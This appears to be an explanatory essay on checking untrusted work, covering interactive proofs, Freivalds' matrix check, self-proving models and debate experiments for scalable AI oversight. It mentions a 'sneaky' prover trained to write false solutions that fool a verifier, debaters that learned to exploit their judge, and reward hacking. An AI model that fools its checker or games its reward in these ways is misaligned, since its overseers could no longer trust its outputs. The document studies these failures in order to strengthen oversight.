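Some checks work whatever the producer's motives are. Computer scientists have studied them since the 1980s as interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) states the two guarantees the verifier must offer. Let F(x) be the correct answer to question x, and y the answer the prover gives.

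- Completeness: if y = F(x), an honest prover can always get the verifier to accept.
- Soundness: if y ≠ F(x), the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever the prover does.

The number s is called the soundness error. Checking must also take much less work than finding the answer, since otherwise the verifier could do the calculation itself. Soundness covers every possible prover, including one that is careless, dishonest or trained for years to pass, so the verifier doesn't need a rival to point out a false claim.

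#### Freivalds' check

A simple example is a test of whether one table is the product of two others, which Freivalds published in 1977, according to *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016). It can be applied to the company's table of expected claims, which comes from multiplying its sales by its failure rates.

| Machines sold, in hundreds | Basic | Classic | Deluxe |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 10 | 10 |
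| South | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| West | 10 | 10 | 20 |

| Claims per hundred machines | Pump | Heater | Seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Classic | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Deluxe | 1 | 0 | 2 |

North's pump claims, for example, are 20 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 50. Suppose the company hands over the false table, in which North has 60 pump claims and 20 heater claims, and South has 60 and 50. The checker proceeds as follows:

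1. Toss a coin for each type of fault and keep the columns that come up heads. Here these are pumps and seals.
2. Add those columns in the table of rates. This gives 2 for Basic, 2 for Classic and 3 for Deluxe.
3. Multiply by the sales. North should have 20 × 2 + 10 × 2 + 10 × 3 = 90 claims for pumps and seals, South 80 and West 100.
4. Add the same columns in the company's table. This gives 100, 70 and 100, so the table is wrong.

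The check would have missed the error if the coins had kept both pumps and heaters or neither, which happens half the time. One round misses any error at most half the time. To see why, suppose a figure is wrong by d, and its column's coin is tossed last. The errors in the other columns kept add up to some number e in that row. The row is then out by e if the last coin is tails and by e + d if it is heads. These can't both be zero, so at least one side of the coin reveals the error.

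Kundeti (2009) notes in *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* that the chance of a miss falls exponentially with independent repeats. After 20 rounds it is less than one in a million. The checker can get a similar result from a single round by using random numbers from a large range instead of coin flips. *Maverick* (2026), which uses the check to verify language model output, puts the chance of a miss at no more than one divided by the number of possible values.

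Adding up each row is the same check with every coin showing heads. The false table passes because the company knows that pattern in advance. Tossing the coins at random removes this weakness, but only if the company hands over its table before the toss.

How much work Freivalds' check saves depends on the size of the tables. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while one round of checking takes about three million. Twenty rounds take about 60 million, or 6% of the original work. For the three-by-three tables, even one round takes about as much work as redoing the multiplication. *Maverick* also notes that the check saves nothing when the second table has only one column. A checker should therefore recompute the warranty provision and keep Freivalds' check for very large calculations.

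The guarantee depends on the checker making no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) stresses that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, but people don't check that reliably. If a person overlooks half of the mismatches at random, a false table survives a round with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. After 20 rounds, the chance of missing it is about 0.3%, some 3,000 times as high as for a computer.

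#### Models that prove their answers

Amit and colleagues trained a small language model to supply such proofs itself. The model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000, meaning the largest number that divides both. For 360 and 84, the answer is 12. As proof, it had to give two whole numbers to multiply the original numbers by so that the products add up to the answer. For example, −3 and 13 work here because −3 × 360 + 13 × 84 = 12.

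A verifier only needs to confirm that 12 divides both 360 and 84 and that the given integer combination of them equals 12. Any number that divides both 360 and 84 also divides every such combination, so it divides 12 and can't be larger. A false answer always fails one of these checks. An answer of 6 fails because no integer combination equals 6, and an answer of 24 fails because 24 doesn't divide 84.

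| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The first model is almost always right, but a user can't tell from its average accuracy whether a particular answer is right. The second is right nearly as often, but it can't prove about 38 in 100 of its answers. Those failures take up the user's time but don't mislead anyone. Including the intermediate steps in the training examples made the largest difference, and the models could then prove some answers that needed more steps than the examples contained.

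Each task needs its own trained model and a hand-designed verifier. That is feasible for arithmetic, but nobody can write a verifier that accepts only the correct failure rate for next year's machines.

#### Facts from outside the calculation

Most accounts also depend on facts that can only be looked up, such as whether a customer bought a machine. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no single-prover method works for every calculation that relies on an outside source. If the result depends on every lookup being right, the checker has to repeat them all.

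Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the calculation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the lookups are wrong. If the result can withstand errors in a share ε of the lookups, the checker needs to repeat only some multiple of 1/ε lookups. Suppose a bank would grant the loan unless more than 5% of 12,000 sales were false. Then 1/ε is 20, and a few dozen lookups are enough. The calculation based on the chemical plant's valve log is not robust, because three wrong entries in 5,000 would change the conclusion.

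Later lookups often depend on earlier ones, as when an invoice names the contract to read next. A dishonest prover could then adjust its earlier answers to suit the checker's questions. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send a checksum of all its answers at the start.

They suggest making human judgements more robust by rewording a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This could help with the repair notes, although people who share a misconception will repeat it. The method also covers only the lookups the calculation calls for, so it can't reveal sales that are missing from the ledger.

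### What an opponent adds

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. It is useful when an argument is too long for the judge to check but the opposing system can find its weak point.

Suppose the company has 1,024 contracts with different guarantee terms and has misread one of them. A checker who reads ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding it. If a rival has worked through all the contracts and disputes the total, both sides give a subtotal for each half of them. Since the totals differ, at least one pair of subtotals must differ, so they split a half where the subtotals differ and repeat the process. After ten splits, the dispute is down to one contract, which the checker reads.

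This works if either side is honest and capable. If both have misread the contract in the same way, they agree on the total and the checker never examines the calculations behind it. Chen and colleagues say debate assumes that the two systems have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. The last assumption holds only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one. It fails when an argument is obfuscated, so that even the rival system has great difficulty finding the flaw.

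A second source can also help without being an opponent. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), an essay on the computer scientist's work, describes proofs in which a verifier checks two provers against each other, like suspects in a crime. In principle, this lets the verifier check enormous calculations with very little work. An auditor does something similar by asking a company and its distributor separately for the serial numbers delivered on a randomly chosen day. Both may want to lie, but they would have to prepare matching answers for every day.

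### Experiments with debate

The experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. In most of them, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. A program checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. Each debate had three rounds.

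| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive arguments from several drafts, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. A producer whose accounts have to satisfy reviewers is like the single adviser. Letting judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

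In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. On all nine, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Debate also made them more accurate than answering without help when they couldn't see the source text, but on the other tasks it helped little or not at all. When advisers could choose which answer to defend, they usually chose the right one, but judges found them about as convincing when they chose the wrong one. With debate, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices, though slightly worse at accepting right ones.

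In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge that could read the stories reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 76% after a debate. Kenton and colleagues also found that judges did best when they had the source text. If the company will hand over the repair log, a competent checker should probably read it before anyone arranges a debate about it.

These experiments used models that are now old. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer ones in a setting closer to checking an account. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a copy of it served as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker judge saw the problem and the solution. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, compared with a single adviser.

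| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be chance. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tests the critic's points instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had the critic's points. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test both conditions on old accounts before it pays for an AI critic.

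Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, because one independent critique gave most of the benefit. A single list of objections also takes much less work to produce than a full debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people in total judged claims about little-known technologies. About half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Groups that used weighted voting improved from 45.8% to 65.3%.

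Even after the debate, individual judges did only slightly better than a coin toss. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Researchers have also started to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which this reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, compared with training on an AI judge's ratings. In another study, the debaters became more accurate in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. An opponent can therefore reduce the errors that a judge tends to miss, but doesn't reliably remove them.

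### Using an opponent only in training

An opponent can also do its work before anyone writes the account. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, at OpenAI, trained a large model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. Each round had two stages:

1. The small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those from earlier rounds.
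2. The large model learned two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the verifier accepted.

People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. For comparison, the researchers trained another model only to get the right answer. It solved more problems, but people found its solutions harder to judge, and late in training much of its writing was unintelligible. Making solutions readable therefore reduced accuracy somewhat, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

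Early sneaky solutions had several obvious mistakes, while later ones had a single subtle flaw, such as a wrong translation from words into an equation. People seemed to find the subtle flaws harder to spot, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. The verifier became harder to fool, but training went badly when it was either 10,000 times smaller than the large model or the same size.

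For accounts, this suggests training a producer against a sneaky version of itself and then giving the producer's work to an ordinary checker. The method needs problems with known answers. A developer could use past ledgers that accountants have corrected, but they have no such answers for most safety arguments. The training also produces a model that is good at writing convincing false solutions, and the developer would have to keep that model away from real accounts.

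### Which parts of an account need one

A useful test is whether the producer can give the checker something that a false claim couldn't also supply.

| Claim in the account | Can one checker settle it? | What an opponent could add |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic is right | Yes, by recomputing | Nothing |
| The stated program gives this figure | Yes, by re-running it | Nothing |
| A recorded sale took place | Usually, with evidence from the customer | Evidence that the company and customer are colluding |
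| Nothing is missing | Only if there is a reliable independent total | The missing item |
| The failure rate is reasonable | Rarely before the claims arrive | Contrary evidence and a different rate |
| The safety argument covers every cause | Rarely | A cause that it leaves out |

Completeness is difficult to check because no single document can prove that nothing is missing. One document, such as the distributor's invoice, can prove that something is missing, and an opponent has a reason to look for it. With a trustworthy factory count, however, the checker can test completeness without an opponent.

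An opponent helps less decisively when the dispute is over an assumption. The opponent can find the batch that fails at 5%, but can also pick the worst of ten batches and present it as typical. The checker still has to judge which evidence is better, and debate doesn't guarantee that the more persuasive side is right. If the producer is honest, an impartial checker who searches for evidence against the 3% figure may do nearly as well. An opponent is more valuable when the producer gains from a low figure, because the producer will have offered only evidence that supports it.

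### Substitutes for an assigned opponent

Even when nobody has the job of opposing an account, someone may have a reason to do it.

A short-seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. The profit can pay for research that an auditor's fee might not cover. Short-sellers and journalists questioned the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years while its auditor approved them. In 2020 the company admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably didn't exist. But short-sellers also profit from false alarms, and in 2019 the German regulator temporarily banned new bets against Wirecard's shares. Published calculations would help outsiders test the claims of both the company and the short-sellers. Short-selling doesn't help with a private company or a chemical plant, and short-sellers have little reason to look for understated profits.

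Rival experts appear when someone on the other side of a deal relies on the same account. If another firm wants to buy the coffee-machine company, a higher warranty provision supports a lower price, so the buyer's engineers will look for the faulty pumps and the seller's will look for reasons to keep the rate at 3%. Both teams have an interest in the result, but they can make good opponents if they see the same records. The plant's neighbours have just as much at stake but may be unable to afford an expert, so a regulator could pay for one.

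Rewards for finding errors attract people with no other stake. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long paid readers $2.56 for each mistake they find in his books. For financial misconduct, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. Such rewards can motivate employees who know about the missing sales file, which outside checkers may never see.

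A reward has to cover the unsuccessful searches too. If a full check costs £600 and finds a serious error 2% of the time, the reward must exceed £30,000, about twice the warranty provision. If the company publishes its calculation record and an AI system can search it for £12, a reward of just over £600 is enough. Cheap searches would also lead to many false reports, so each report should identify the disputed step and give evidence against it. The company shouldn't run the scheme alone, because it could reject valid reports, and an employee could plant an error for a friend to find.

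Later outcomes can expose a wrong estimate without anyone arguing against it. For a fair test, the company must commit to its forecast in advance, and the count of claims should come from the repair firm, because the company could make its estimate look accurate by refusing valid claims. Outcomes are of little use to a bank that has already made the loan, or for checking the plant's two cooling pumps, because both pumps failing together would be the accident the safety account was meant to rule out.
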